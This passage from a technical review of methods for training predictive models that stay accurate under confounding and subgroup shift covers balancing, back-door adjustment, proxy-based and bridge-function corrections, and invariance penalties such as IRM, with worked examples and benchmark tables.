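| Twelve other methods | 0.56–0.59 | 0.34–0.42 |

The twelve other methods include several that penalise differences between sources. Most of them scored within a few hundredths of ordinary training, about as much as results varied between repeated runs.

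The methods that did clearly better all balance the data in some way. Last-layer retraining uses a balanced dataset in its second stage. LISA blends pairs of training examples that have the same label but different sources, or the same source but different labels. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Teney and colleagues suggesting that LISA's gains may come from the balance this creates rather than from the blending.

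Subsampling did at least as well as upsampling even though it discarded 60% of the training data. It was ahead in all four collections, though only slightly in the one where the confounder was the source. This fits the earlier finding that large networks can memorise rare examples, in which case repeating them adds little.

Balancing did not solve the problem, however. When the task was to predict death from clinical notes and the confounder was where the patient was admitted from, subsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 0.37 to 0.47, still below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

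The comparison may also underestimate some of the more complex methods. Tan and colleagues chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on data with the same link as the training data. Relying on the confounder helps on such data, so this procedure can favour settings that leave the dependence in place. For group DRO, their formula takes the maximum over sources rather than cells. The S and M example shows that this version does little to discourage the dependence, so its poor result is weak evidence about group DRO with cells as groups.

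The main comparison leaves out back-door adjustment. An appendix reports its worst-group accuracy on five of the six collections:

| Task | Confounder | ERM | Back-door adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | Source | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Hate speech | Source | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Death in hospital | Sex | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Toxic comments | Race | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Genre | 0.36 | 0.33 |

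Tan and colleagues say they left out back-door adjustment because it performed worse and was not designed for networks in which training changes every layer. But it beat ERM on two of the five collections, even though it used default settings and the ERM scores were the tuned ones from the main comparison. Subsampling beat it on all five, so these results give no reason to prefer back-door adjustment for such networks.

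The result for drug abuse looks inconsistent with the gains Ding and colleagues found on the same notes, but they used logistic regression on fixed features and measured how well the model ranked the notes, not how many it classified correctly. Tan and colleagues still suggest that developers consider back-door adjustment when a model fails a test with artificial shifts.

### Confounders with many values

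All of these experiments used confounders with two values. Many real confounders have more, which makes equal cells hard to achieve. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, each taking one of 100 medicines, and only two patients on the rarest medicine died. Two outcomes and 100 medicines make 200 cells, and subsampling would leave two patients in each, or 400 in total. If nobody on some medicine had died, subsampling would leave no patients at all.

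Several confounders together cause the same problem, because ten variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations. Back-door adjustment copes better because its model can share what it learns about the input across all combinations, but it still needs P(z) for each one. Landeiro and Culotta had two confounders and thousands of reviews, so they could count the combinations directly. For more confounders, they propose treating them as independent and multiplying their separate frequencies, or modelling only the relations between pairs.

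The basic formulas extend to continuous confounders, such as pollution levels or how heavily someone smokes, although Tan and colleagues describe them as an open problem. The balancing weight simplifies to P(y)/P(y|z), so a developer could estimate how the label rate depends on a confounder such as age and calculate each patient's weight from that. If 10% of all patients have a disease but only 1% of 30-year-olds do, an ill 30-year-old gets a weight of 10. In back-door adjustment, the average over P(z) becomes an average over the ages of all the patients in the training data.

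If the estimated relation between age and disease is wrong, the weights leave part of the link in place. At ages where the disease is very rare, a few patients also get enormous weights. Dividing age into bands avoids estimating a curve but leaves the link within each band. In a band for everyone over 65, the 90-year-olds are still more likely to be ill than the 66-year-olds, so a model can still improve its predictions by learning to recognise signs of very old age.

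## Correcting for a confounder that was not recorded

Hospitals often don't record a variable, such as income, that affects both a patient's test results and the diagnosis. Without a record of this confounder, U, a developer can't balance the cells or average over the values of U. Several methods can still correct a model for a subgroup shift, where only the shares P(U) change, by using other variables that carry information about U. Most build on a formula for an easier case, where the training data include U.

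### The subgroup adjustment formula

Suppose the training records give each patient's subgroup, but the new hospital supplies only inputs, without labels or subgroups. This can happen when the subgroup is a sensitive category that developers may collect for training but can't use afterwards. Write p for the training distribution and q for the new one. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues start from the weighted average over subgroups:

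q(Y|X) = Σ q(Y|X,u) q(u|X)

Behaviour within subgroups is stable, so q(Y|X,u) equals p(Y|X,u). By Bayes' rule, q(u|X) is q(X|u) q(u) / q(X). Stability lets us replace q(X|u) with p(X|u), which is p(u|X) p(X) / p(u). The result is

q(Y|X) = [p(X)/q(X)] Σ p(Y|X,u) p(u|X) q(u)/p(u)

The factor in front is the same for every label, so we can drop it and rescale the results to add up to 1:

q(Y|X) ∝ Σ p(Y|X,u) p(u|X) q(u)/p(u)

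The training data provide everything on the right except the ratios q(u)/p(u), and these follow from the new inputs. The new share of an input x is q(x) = Σ p(x|u) q(u). Dividing by p(x) gives

q(x)/p(x) = Σ p(u|x) q(u)/p(u)

This gives one linear equation for each value of the input, with the ratios as unknowns. If the input has too many values to count, a developer can count a classifier's predictions instead. Lipton and colleagues had already used the same equations for label shift, with Y in place of U.

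In the earlier fever example, half of the training patients were in intensive care and half had a fever. Of those with a fever, 80% were on the general ward, compared with 20% of those without. Suppose 78.8% of the new patients have a fever. The equations are

0.8 r_ward + 0.2 r_intensive = 0.788/0.5 = 1.576

0.2 r_ward + 0.8 r_intensive = 0.212/0.5 = 0.424

The solution is r_ward = 1.96 and r_intensive = 0.04, so the share of patients in intensive care has fallen from 50% to 2%. For a patient with a fever, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.8 × 1.96 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.477 for complications and 1.099 for no complications. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives a risk of 30.3%. For a patient without a fever, the risk is 23.8%. These are the true risks after the shift, which neither standard correction recovered.

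The ratios are more precise when the inputs differ more between subgroups. With 1,000 new patients, the estimated share in intensive care has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the fever rates had been 52% and 48% instead of 80% and 20%, the standard error would be about 40 points.

### Why weighting the inputs is not enough

A covariate-shift correction leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, as described earlier, because its weights, q(x)/p(x), depend on the input alone:

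p(x,y) × q(x)/p(x) = q(x) p(y|x)

No other choice of input weights would help, because patients with the same input always get the same weight.

The ratios q(u)/p(u) can differ between patients with the same input. Among training patients without a fever, those in intensive care get a weight of 0.04 and those on the ward get 1.96. Weighting reduces the share in intensive care from 80% to 7.5%, which lowers the estimated risk from 60% to the correct 23.8%.

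If U is missing and P(Y|X) can change freely, unlabelled data can't determine the new P(Y|X). The earlier example of two worlds with the same inputs showed this, and *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) also notes it. We then need more variables or assumptions.

### Recovering the subgroups from a proxy and a concept

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues add two variables to the training data. The proxy, W, carries noisy information about U, just as the region where patients live carries noisy information about their income. The concept, C, which is unrelated to concept shift, carries the whole effect of X on Y. For example, a doctor's summary of an infection depends on the test results and determines how they affect the diagnosis. The training data contain X, C, W and Y, while the new data contain only X.

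The method relies on two independence assumptions. Within a subgroup, the proxy W must provide no information about X, C or Y. Among people in the same subgroup with the same concept C, X and W must provide no further information about Y.

To see how this reveals the subgroups, take only the patients for whom a doctor noted an infection (the figures are invented):

| Temperature and region | Share of these patients | Share who are in this row and have the disease |
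|---|---|---|
| High, north | 31% | 17.4% |
| High, south | 19% | 6.6% |
| Normal, north | 19% | 8.6% |
| Normal, south | 31% | 7.4% |

Arrange each column of figures as a matrix, with a row for each temperature, a column for each region and a semicolon between rows:

A = [0.31, 0.19; 0.19, 0.31]

B = [0.174, 0.066; 0.086, 0.074]

Both matrices are sums over the hidden income groups. Under the two assumptions, each group contributes the same pattern to B as to A, multiplied by the group's disease rate. An eigendecomposition of A⁻¹B separates the groups by finding the vectors that the matrix only stretches or shrinks (eigenvectors) and the factors by which it does so (eigenvalues). The eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.2, the disease rates of the two income groups. The left eigenvectors, each scaled so that its entries add up to 1, are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). So 80% of one group live in the north,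 compared with 20% of the other.

Once p(W|U) is known, we can use the regions of patients with a given input to work out how likely each subgroup is for that input. Further linear equations give the remaining quantities in the adjustment formula, which are p(Y|X,u) and, from the new inputs, q(u)/p(u).

The eigendecomposition doesn't show which group is richer. This doesn't affect the result, because the formula adds up the terms for all subgroups, and swapping their names only changes the order of the terms.

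The calculation fails if the subgroups have the same disease rate for a given concept, because the eigenvectors are then not unique. It also requires X and W to have at least as many values as there are subgroups. Finally, temperature must affect the disease only through the concept, which here is the doctor's note. Otherwise, the disease rate within an income group would differ between the rows of the table, and B would no longer have the required form.

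Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the method on the simulation described earlier, in which one of two subgroups grew from 10% to 90% of the data. With the inputs sorted into two clusters, the typical error of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.194 to 0.056. For continuous inputs, they trained a neural network, structured to follow the causal graph, to reconstruct all the variables from a hidden subgroup. Its ranking score on the new data was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for no correction and 0.92 for a correction with the true subgroups. A similar network without this structure scored 0.67, so the extra variables alone weren't enough. With the noisiest proxy, the continuous version of the eigendecomposition did worse than no correction.

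### Bridge functions

Recovering the subgroups is difficult, and the adjusted predictions don't strictly require it. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, use a bridge function instead, a technique from causal inference. The bridge function h(w,c) assigns a number to each combination of proxy and concept, chosen so that its average matches the average label for every input:

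E_p[Y|c,x] = Σ h(w,c) p(w|c,x)

In the example above, 62% of patients with a high temperature live in the north and 48% have the disease. For patients with a normal temperature, the figures are 38% and 32%. This gives two equations that don't involve income:

0.62 h(north) + 0.38 h(south) = 0.48

0.38 h(north) + 0.62 h(south) = 0.32

The solution is h(north) = 0.733 and h(south) = 0.067. These values are further apart than the two regions' disease rates, 52% and 28%, because region is only a noisy measure of income, so a difference in region understates the difference in income behind it.

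The bridge function stays valid after the shift because its average within each income group is the group's disease rate. For the first group, it is 0.8 × 0.733 + 0.2 × 0.067 = 0.6. Suppose that only 32% of the new hospital's patients with an infection note and a high temperature live in the north. Their predicted disease rate is then 0.32 × 0.733 + 0.68 × 0.067 = 28%. The general formula also averages over the concept:

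E_q[Y|x] = Σ h(w,c) q(w,c|x)

This method allows U to be continuous and doesn't require knowing the number of subgroups, but the new hospital's unlabelled data must include the proxy W and the concept C as well as the inputs X. Once the model has learned from these data how W and C depend on X, it can make predictions from X alone.

The method also requires completeness, meaning that the inputs must vary enough with U. Formally, the only function of U that averages to zero for every combination of x and c is the zero function. Otherwise, a bridge function could be wrong about some subgroups in ways that cancel out in the training data.

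In the same simulation, the bridge method's accuracy and ranking score stayed nearly constant as the first subgroup grew from 10% to 90%, while the earlier methods got worse. Having W in the new data doesn't seem to explain this advantage, because the eigendecomposition method didn't improve when Tsai and colleagues gave it the same information. They also tested the bridge method on an image regression task where the confounder was an object's rotation, a continuous variable. Its error stayed close to that of a model trained on the new data, even when most of the new images had rotations that were rare in training.

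### Several environments instead of a concept

In many problems, no recorded variable carries the whole effect of X on Y. Tsai and colleagues show that labelled data from several environments can replace the concept if the environments have different mixes of subgroups. The bridge function now depends on the proxy and the input, and it must match the average label in every environment r:

E_r[Y|x] = Σ m(w,x) p_r(w|x)

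When there are two subgroups and the proxy takes two values, two hospitals provide two equations for the two unknowns at each x. In general, the number of environments and the number of proxy values must each be at least the number of subgroups. The new hospital must supply X and W.

If U is continuous, no finite number of environments is enough in general. In the counterexample from Tsai and colleagues, U is an angle between −π and π. For some input x, its density in environment r is

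p(u|x,r) = [1 + cos(ru)] / 2π

Suppose there are k training environments, and a proposed bridge function is wrong by cos((k+1)u) for people with angle u. In each of the k environments, the positive and negative errors cancel exactly, so the function fits all the training data. In environment k + 1, they don't cancel, and the average error is 1/2. If that environment is added to the training data, an error of cos((k+2)u) causes the same problem in environment k + 2. Such a rapidly oscillating error may be unrealistic, and with suitable smoothness assumptions, more environments reduce the error. In some experiments with a continuous U, adaptation worked with only two environments.

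The table shows ranking scores on three simulated tasks, each with two subgroups and three training environments:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Bridge function | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Model trained on the new data | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The bridge function closed about 59% of the gap between the first and last rows in task 1, 77% in task 2 and 22% in task 3.

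The results on real chest X-rays were weaker. The model had to recognise X-rays with no abnormal findings, and the researchers changed the link between this label and the patient's sex by resampling. In the training data, 10% of the women and 90% of the men had normal X-rays. The proxy was age, and the concept was a numerical summary of the radiologist's report. The bridge function recovered much of the lost performance, but the label itself came from the report, so the new data largely revealed the labels even though they were not given separately.

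The version with two environments and no reports did only marginally better than an ordinary model trained on the pooled data, and no better than similar models that used no new data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the environments were too few or too similar. Age may also have been a poor proxy for the hidden subgroup. One subgroup consists of women with normal X-rays and men with abnormal ones, and the other consists of everyone else. Half of the X-rays in each subgroup are normal, so even if age is strongly related to abnormal findings, it is little help in predicting the subgroup unless that relation differs between men and women.

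### Using one proxy without a concept

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs less data. It uses either one proxy for the confounder or several training environments, only one of which has to be labelled. After training, the model needs only new inputs.

Their method has three steps. A neural network first learns p(u|x) by predicting the proxy through a small number of hidden subgroups:

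p(w|x) = Σ p(w|u) p(u|x)

A second network then learns a separate predictor, or expert, for each subgroup and averages their predictions, weighted by p(u|x). For new data, the model multiplies these weights by q(u)/p(u), which it estimates with the linear equations described earlier.

To make up for the missing concept, Prashant and colleagues assume that every subgroup has some inputs that almost certainly come from it. If each subgroup has at least one input that belongs to it with probability η or higher, the error in p(u|x) is at most proportional to (1 − η)/(2η − 1), which is 0.33 for η = 0.8 and 0.01 for η = 0.99. They argue that η approaches 1 as the number of informative features grows.

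They present the final predictor as a consequence of knowing p(u|x), but p(u|x) alone does not determine it. In the fever example, patients with a fever have an overall risk of 40%, and 80% of them are on the ward. Two experts that predict 30% for the ward and 80% for intensive care fit these data, but so do two experts that both predict 40%. After the shift, nearly all patients with a fever are on the ward, so the first pair gives the correct 30.3%, while the second still gives 40%. In practice, the experts share all their layers except the last, which limits the possible solutions and may be why the method works.

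The experiments used simulated data and five tasks based on US census surveys. In the three census tasks with a proxy (employment, insurance and commuting), the minority subgroup grew from 5% to 95%:

| Task | Hidden confounder | Ordinary training | Tsai and colleagues | Prashant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with one proxy | Artificial | 48.4% | 48.5% | 89.6% |
| Employment | Disability | 67.0% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
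| Public health insurance | Age | 77.6% | – | 80.9% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | State | 55.2% | 55.9% | 65.8% |
| Income | State | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Same address a year ago | State | 75.5% | 65.7% | 75.8% |

The comparison provides little evidence about bridge functions. The version in the table needs both a proxy and several environments, and Prashant and colleagues replaced whichever was missing with random noise. The insurance and commuting tasks used artificial proxies, and only the employment task used recorded ones (whether people had public insurance and whether they lived independently). The gain there was 4 points, and another method, which was given the true subgroups during training, was within a point of the same accuracy.

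### When the proxy misses some subgroups

A real proxy may not distinguish all the subgroups. In their drone example, Rahiminasab and colleagues consider an expert inspector who gives the same grade to several levels of quality. They group the values of U that the proxy can't distinguish, and show that the predictor for a new environment can still be unique if the training environments mix these groups in sufficiently different ways.

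However, this requires the groups to capture every difference that affects the outcome. Suppose two levels of quality get the same grade but produce drones with different speeds. If a new manufacturer makes more of the slower kind, the grades won't change, so no method based on grades can detect the difference. Rahiminasab and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this condition directly.

Their algorithm also chooses which new examples an expert should inspect, and uses a small number of labels from the new environment. The table gives the mean squared error under the largest shift they tested:

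| Data | Few new labels, no proxy | Tsai and colleagues | Rahiminasab and colleagues | All the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, continuous proxy | 0.73 | 1.09 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Simulation, discrete proxy | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Images | 1.26 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Infant health | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| US census | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

The method of Prashant and colleagues, which needs a discrete proxy, had an error of 0.47 in the second simulation. In three of the five cases, the bridge method did worse than a model that ignored the proxy and used a few new labels. This suggests that a few labels can help more than a poor proxy. The researchers generated the confounder, proxy and outcome in all five cases, even where the inputs came from real people.

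### Predicting the confounder

A simpler approach is to treat the proxy as if it were the confounder and adjust for it. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) notes that this reduces bias in causal estimates if the confounder acts monotonically, for example if higher income always lowers the risk of disease. Landeiro and Culotta's 2017 method applies the idea to prediction, using a second classifier to predict the confounder Z. The method is designed to produce a model that works under any confounding shift, meaning any change in P(Y|Z), so it needs no data from after the shift.

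The second classifier learns gender from a separate set of users whose gender is known, then predicts it for the users in the main training set. Correlation matching, described earlier, corrects for errors in these predictions. Landeiro and Culotta estimate the size of the errors by repeatedly training the gender classifier on part of the separate set and testing it on the rest.

Correlation matching also made the predicted genders more accurate. When the true correlation was 0.8, their F1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.90. This is plausible because a strong correlation makes the label good evidence of a person's gender. Estimating the correlation equally well by discarding uncertain predictions would have required removing 60% of 1,500 users.

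The benefit depends on the gender classifier. The table shows how much the main classifier's F1 score varied across different shifts (its standard deviation), so lower is better:

| F1 of the gender classifier | Raw predictions | Correlation matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.064 | 0.021 |
| 0.67 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| 0.65 | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| 0.56 | 0.072 | 0.124 |

Landeiro and Culotta conclude that correlation matching is worthwhile if the gender classifier's F1 score is above about 0.65.

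Developers can't use such predictions as the proxy W in the earlier methods. Those methods require the proxy to be independent of the input within each subgroup, but a gender predicted from someone's tweets is calculated from the input.

### Which conditions can be checked

The methods for subgroup shift share several conditions, and data can test only some of them:

| Condition | What the data can show |
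|---|---|
| Behaviour within subgroups is stable | Sometimes that it is false, never that it is true |
| Every new subgroup occurs in training | Sometimes that it is false, never that it is true |
| The proxy is informative | How many subgroups it distinguishes, but not how many it misses |
| The proxy and concept are independent of other variables as assumed | Usually nothing, because U is missing |
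| There are enough environments | How many clearly different mixes the proxy reveals |

The first two conditions limit the possible new inputs. In the fever example, 80% of ward patients and 20% of intensive-care patients have a fever, so any mix of the two must have a rate between 20% and 80%. If 90% of the new patients had a fever, the equations would put the share in intensive care at −17%. This impossible result would mean that either behaviour within the subgroups had changed or the new hospital had a subgroup that was absent from training. A share between 0% and 100% would not prove that behaviour within the subgroups was unchanged, because the risk of complications in either group could change without affecting how many patients have a fever.

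If a subgroup is absent from training, q(u)/p(u) is infinite, so the adjustment formula can't represent it. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* shows that a missing cell need not be fatal if the confounder is on record. Suppose the training data contain no waterbirds photographed on water. New photographs taken on water are then a mixture of landbirds, whose appearance on water is known from training, and the missing waterbirds. If s is the share of landbirds among them,

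q(waterbird | x, water) = 1 − s × p(x | landbird, water) / q(x | water)

The method estimates the shares by matching the old and new distributions. It depends on knowing the background of every new photograph, so it doesn't help when the confounder is unrecorded.

We can test whether a proxy is informative using the matrix A from the infection example. If region were unrelated to income, it would also be unrelated to temperature. The rows of A would then be proportional to each other, and A would have no inverse. The rank of A, which is its number of independent rows, therefore shows how many subgroups the data can distinguish.

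Rahiminasab and colleagues propose a similar check for environments. They calculate how the proxy's average value depends on the inputs in each environment, then measure how many of these patterns are clearly different. In their simulation, this number rose as they made the proxy more detailed. If a more detailed proxy or more varied environments increase the number without improving predictions, they take this as a sign that the proxy misses the part of the confounder that affects the outcome.

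The other conditions are hard to check, so it may be easier to test the corrected predictions on a few new labels. At the hospital, the old model predicts that 60% of patients without a fever will have complications, and the corrected model predicts 23.8%. Among 50 such patients, that means 30 cases under the old model and about 12 under the corrected one.

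## Training for relations that hold in every environment

Most corrections for an unrecorded confounder need data from the new environment, which developers often don't have. Another approach is to use only the relations between features and label that are the same in every training environment, and hope that they also hold elsewhere. In the example with the disease sign S and the scanner's mark M, such a model would follow S. Its accuracy would be lower on the original mix (0.75 against 0.86) but would stay the same if the mix changed.

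### Invariant risk minimisation and variance penalties

Suppose the training scans come from two environments, one with b = 0.9 and one with b = 0.8. In both environments, 75% of the scans with S = 1 show the disease. Of the scans with M = 1, 86% show it in the first environment and 77% in the second. This difference suggests that the relation between M and the disease can change.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) makes use of such differences. It splits the model into a part φ that extracts features from the input and a classifier f that turns these features into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

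minimise Σ R_e(f∘φ), where f must be the best classifier for φ(X) in every environment

If φ extracts only M, the best estimate for a scan with M = 1 is 0.86 in one environment and 0.77 in the other, so no single f is best in both. If φ extracts only S, the same f is best in both.

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) instead adds a penalty when the loss differs between environments:

minimise Σ R_e + β × variance of the R_e

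A model that follows M is wrong for 14% of scans in one environment and 23% in the other. A model that follows S is wrong for 25% in both. If we use these error rates as the losses, S has the lower objective only when β is above about 64, so training with a weaker penalty still selects M. The penalty applies to any difference in loss between environments, whatever its cause, so it would also apply to S if the disease sign were harder to see in one environment.

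Group DRO, with the environments as groups, would choose M here, because 23% is a lower worst-case error than 25%. It protects against the worst of the training environments but not against a mix outside the range of those environments.

Simulations show how much a model could gain by ignoring an unstable feature. In a simulation from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shape determined the label and colour agreed with it in up to 98% of training examples. After the link between colour and label reversed, the accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) fell to 14%, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85%. But that predictor was built to use shape, whereas IRM has to find the stable feature. On coloured digits, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports much smaller gains from IRM. With 500 training images, accuracy after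 the shift was 69% for ERM, 72% for IRM and 82% for a model given no colour information. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90%, 91% and 93%.

### Independence from a recorded confounder

If the confounder Z is on record, a developer can make the model ignore it directly. Tan and colleagues use a definition from Veitch and colleagues (2021). A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if changing Z, with everything else held fixed, would never change its prediction:

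f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Here X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z, for example the scan the same patient would have had at the other hospital. Nobody observes both scans, so developers train for a condition that they can check in the data:

f(X) is independent of Z given Y

In the S and M example, S meets this condition. At both hospitals, S = 1 in 75% of scans from ill patients and 25% of scans from healthy patients. M fails the condition because, even among ill patients, M indicates which hospital took the scan.

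The penalty needs the condition "given Y". At b = 0.9, 70% of scans from the first hospital have S = 1, compared with 30% from the second, because the first has more ill patients. Without the condition, a penalty on dependence between f(X) and Z would therefore discourage the model from using S, the feature we want it to use.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of penalty on images of the digits 5, 6 and 9. In the training data, each digit appeared in two colours that no other digit had. With the penalty conditioned on Y, the network soon reached up to 95% accuracy on familiar colours, new colours and colours swapped between digits. With the other penalty, it took up to 30 passes through the data to reach 90%.

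After this first phase, the network began to use the colours, and its accuracy on the swapped ones fell. The condition allows this because a model that has memorised which colours belong to which digit gives the same prediction for both colours of a 5, so its predictions are independent of colour given the digit. Ruling this out would require training data with the same colour on different digits.

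It was therefore crucial to stop training at the right time. When Galstyan and colleagues chose the model with the best accuracy on familiar colours, it scored 100% on those and 34% on swapped ones. When they chose by accuracy on new colours, the model scored about 96% on familiar, swapped and new colours. A developer without any shifted data would have picked the first model.

They also tried IRM on a version with two digits, and it did no better than ERM. They expected it to work in theory, but the relation between colour and digit was the same in all their environments, so IRM had nothing to detect. The environments differed in how often each colour appeared, but each colour still belonged to only one digit.

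### Several pictures of the same person

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, deal with the case where nobody recorded the confounder or the environment, but some pictures are known to show the same person or object. They distinguish core features, whose distribution given the label is stable, from style features such as brightness, image quality or posture. Two pictures of one person with the same label share their core features, so any difference between the predictions must come from style. The method adds a penalty for such differences:

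minimise average loss + λ × average variance of the prediction among pictures with the same label and identity

Only a small fraction of the pictures need a known identity. For example, if one patient had a scan at each hospital, the mark M would differ between the two scans about 90% of the time, so a model that relied on M would receive a large penalty.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's eyeglasses experiment shows the kind of failure the penalty is meant to prevent. They trained a network to tell whether a person in a photograph wore glasses. In the training data, they lowered the quality of the pictures with glasses, and in the test data they reversed this pattern. An ordinary network was wrong on 2% of pictures like those in training and on 65% of those with the pattern reversed. They report that the penalty improved accuracy substantially when image quality, brightness or colour shifted.

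They also describe a naturally occurring case in which classifiers appeared to predict a person's gender from the iris of the eye. Much of their accuracy came from mascara, which was visible in the pictures because software could not cut out the eyelashes completely. Accuracy dropped on pictures of people without cosmetics.

The penalty can't stop the model from using a style feature that never varies among the pictures of one person. If each person's pictures were all taken with a single camera, the model could rely on the camera without any penalty.

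### Weighting the features apart

Stable learning reweights the training examples instead of changing the objective. *Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) describes one such method, DGBR, which weights the examples so that the features are no longer correlated with each other.

Reweighting the training data helps when the model is too simple for the true relation. Suppose the risk of a disease depends only on age but rises steeply after 60, and older patients in the training data more often have a certain type of insurance. A linear model underestimates the risk of the oldest patients, so it uses the insurance to make up part of the difference. If the weights make the insurance equally common at every age, using it no longer improves the model's fit, so a later change in who buys it doesn't make the predictions worse.

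Reweighting the scans to make the features independent doesn't help in the S and M example. At b = 0.9, S and M agree in 68% of scans. Giving these scans a weight of 0.74 and the others 1.56 makes S and M independent. But the weights depend only on the input, so P(Y|X) stays the same, and M still predicts the disease better than S. M is correlated with the label through the hospital, not through S, so making the two features independent doesn't remove that correlation.

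### Which condition suits which causal graph

The methods make different assumptions about how the data arise. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) sets out two assumptions that are common in work on invariance. The first is that the environment does not affect the label directly. The second is that the relation between the chosen features and the label is the same in every environment.

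IRM can reject even a good feature when the label produces the features. Suppose half of the patients are ill in one environment and 20% in another. Of the patients with S = 1, 75% are ill in the first environment and 43% in the second, so IRM would reject S along with M. The condition that f(X) be independent of Z given Y would accept S, because the share of ill patients who have the sign is the same in both environments.

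That condition has the opposite weakness. Suppose smoking and air pollution both cause a disease, half of the people in every area smoke, and the risks are as follows:

| | Polluted area | Clean area |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 90% | 50% |
| Non-smokers | 50% | 10% |

Among ill people, 64% smoke in the polluted area and 83% in the clean one, because illness in clean air is more likely to have another cause. Smoking is therefore not independent of pollution given the disease, so the penalty would discourage the model from using smoking even though smoking causes the disease. The simpler condition, that f(X) be independent of Z, is correct in this case.

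Tan and colleagues extend the condition given Y to cases where the features cause the label, but only if changing Z would not change the label. This excludes pollution and any other confounder that causes the label. It still allows cases where the link between Z and the label comes from how the records were selected.

| Method | Suitable case | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | The relation between the stable features and the label is the same everywhere | The frequency of the label differs between environments |
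| f(X) independent of Z given Y | The label produces the features | The features and Z both cause the label |
| f(X) independent of Z | The features and Z are separate causes of the label | The label produces the features, and its frequency depends on Z |
| Conditional variance penalty | The label and identity produce the core features, and style varies within a person | Each person's pictures all have the same style |
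| Decorrelating weights | The features cause the label, and all common causes are on record | An unrecorded confounder |

All of these conditions allow the model to use features that don't cause the label. The disease causes the sign S, so a model restricted to causes of the disease would have to discard S. Paul and colleagues make a similar point about models that use chemical marks on DNA to estimate how long a person has lived. These marks may track age in every tissue, but they can't cause it.

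### Causal features in 16 prediction tasks

If causal relations are the stable ones, a model that uses only causes of the label should do well in new environments. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset divides naturally into environments, such as groups of people of different races in the diabetes task.

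Nastl and Hardt used existing research to sort the features of each task. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the label and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider set of "arguably causal" features added those where the direction is uncertain or runs both ways. For diabetes, they classed education as causal, obesity as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that the label affects the feature.

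In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy in the original and new environments, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the causal features came last. In 7 tasks, models with all the features also lost less accuracy when moved to the new environments. Models with only the causal features clearly lost less in just one task, predicting death in hospital, where the model predicted the more common label for nearly everyone. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environments.

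Eight tasks had enough environments to run IRM, a version of V-REx and three other causal methods. On those tasks, the five methods did no better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features.

The causal sets were often very small, with 8 of 54 features for predicting whether people vote and 5 of 7,491 for predicting death in hospital. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the more common label. Such a model has hardly any accuracy to lose, so the results are weak evidence of whether the causal relations were stable.

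However, errors in sorting the features probably don't explain the result. Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random sets of features for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill that the question tested. That skill clearly affects whether the student succeeds, so in this task a causal feature made predictions worse in the new environment.

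Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory, which guarantees only that a model of the true causal mechanism has the lowest worst-case error when the other variables can change arbitrarily. The guarantee assumes that every direct cause is recorded and that the mechanism stays fixed. When changes are mild, another model can do much better.

They also suggest why using all the features works. They argue that if the environments are reweighted versions of each other, the best predictor in one is also the best in the rest. This is true if the weights depend only on the features. In the S and M example, the weights also depend on the label, and the best rule after the shift is the opposite of the best rule before it.

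### Unrecorded confounders as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues argue instead that the recorded features rarely include everything that affects the label, and that the missing variables are often confounders whose distribution differs between environments. If so, P(Y|X) differs too, and there may be no invariant relation to find. A model should then learn how the relation differs between environments, and use any feature that carries information about the confounder, whether or not that feature causes the label.

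In their simulation, a line fitted to pooled data had the wrong slope, and IRM, V-REx and group DRO did no better. When they added summaries of each environment's inputs, such as the average and spread, the regression recovered the right direction. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further, and a model given the confounder itself did best.

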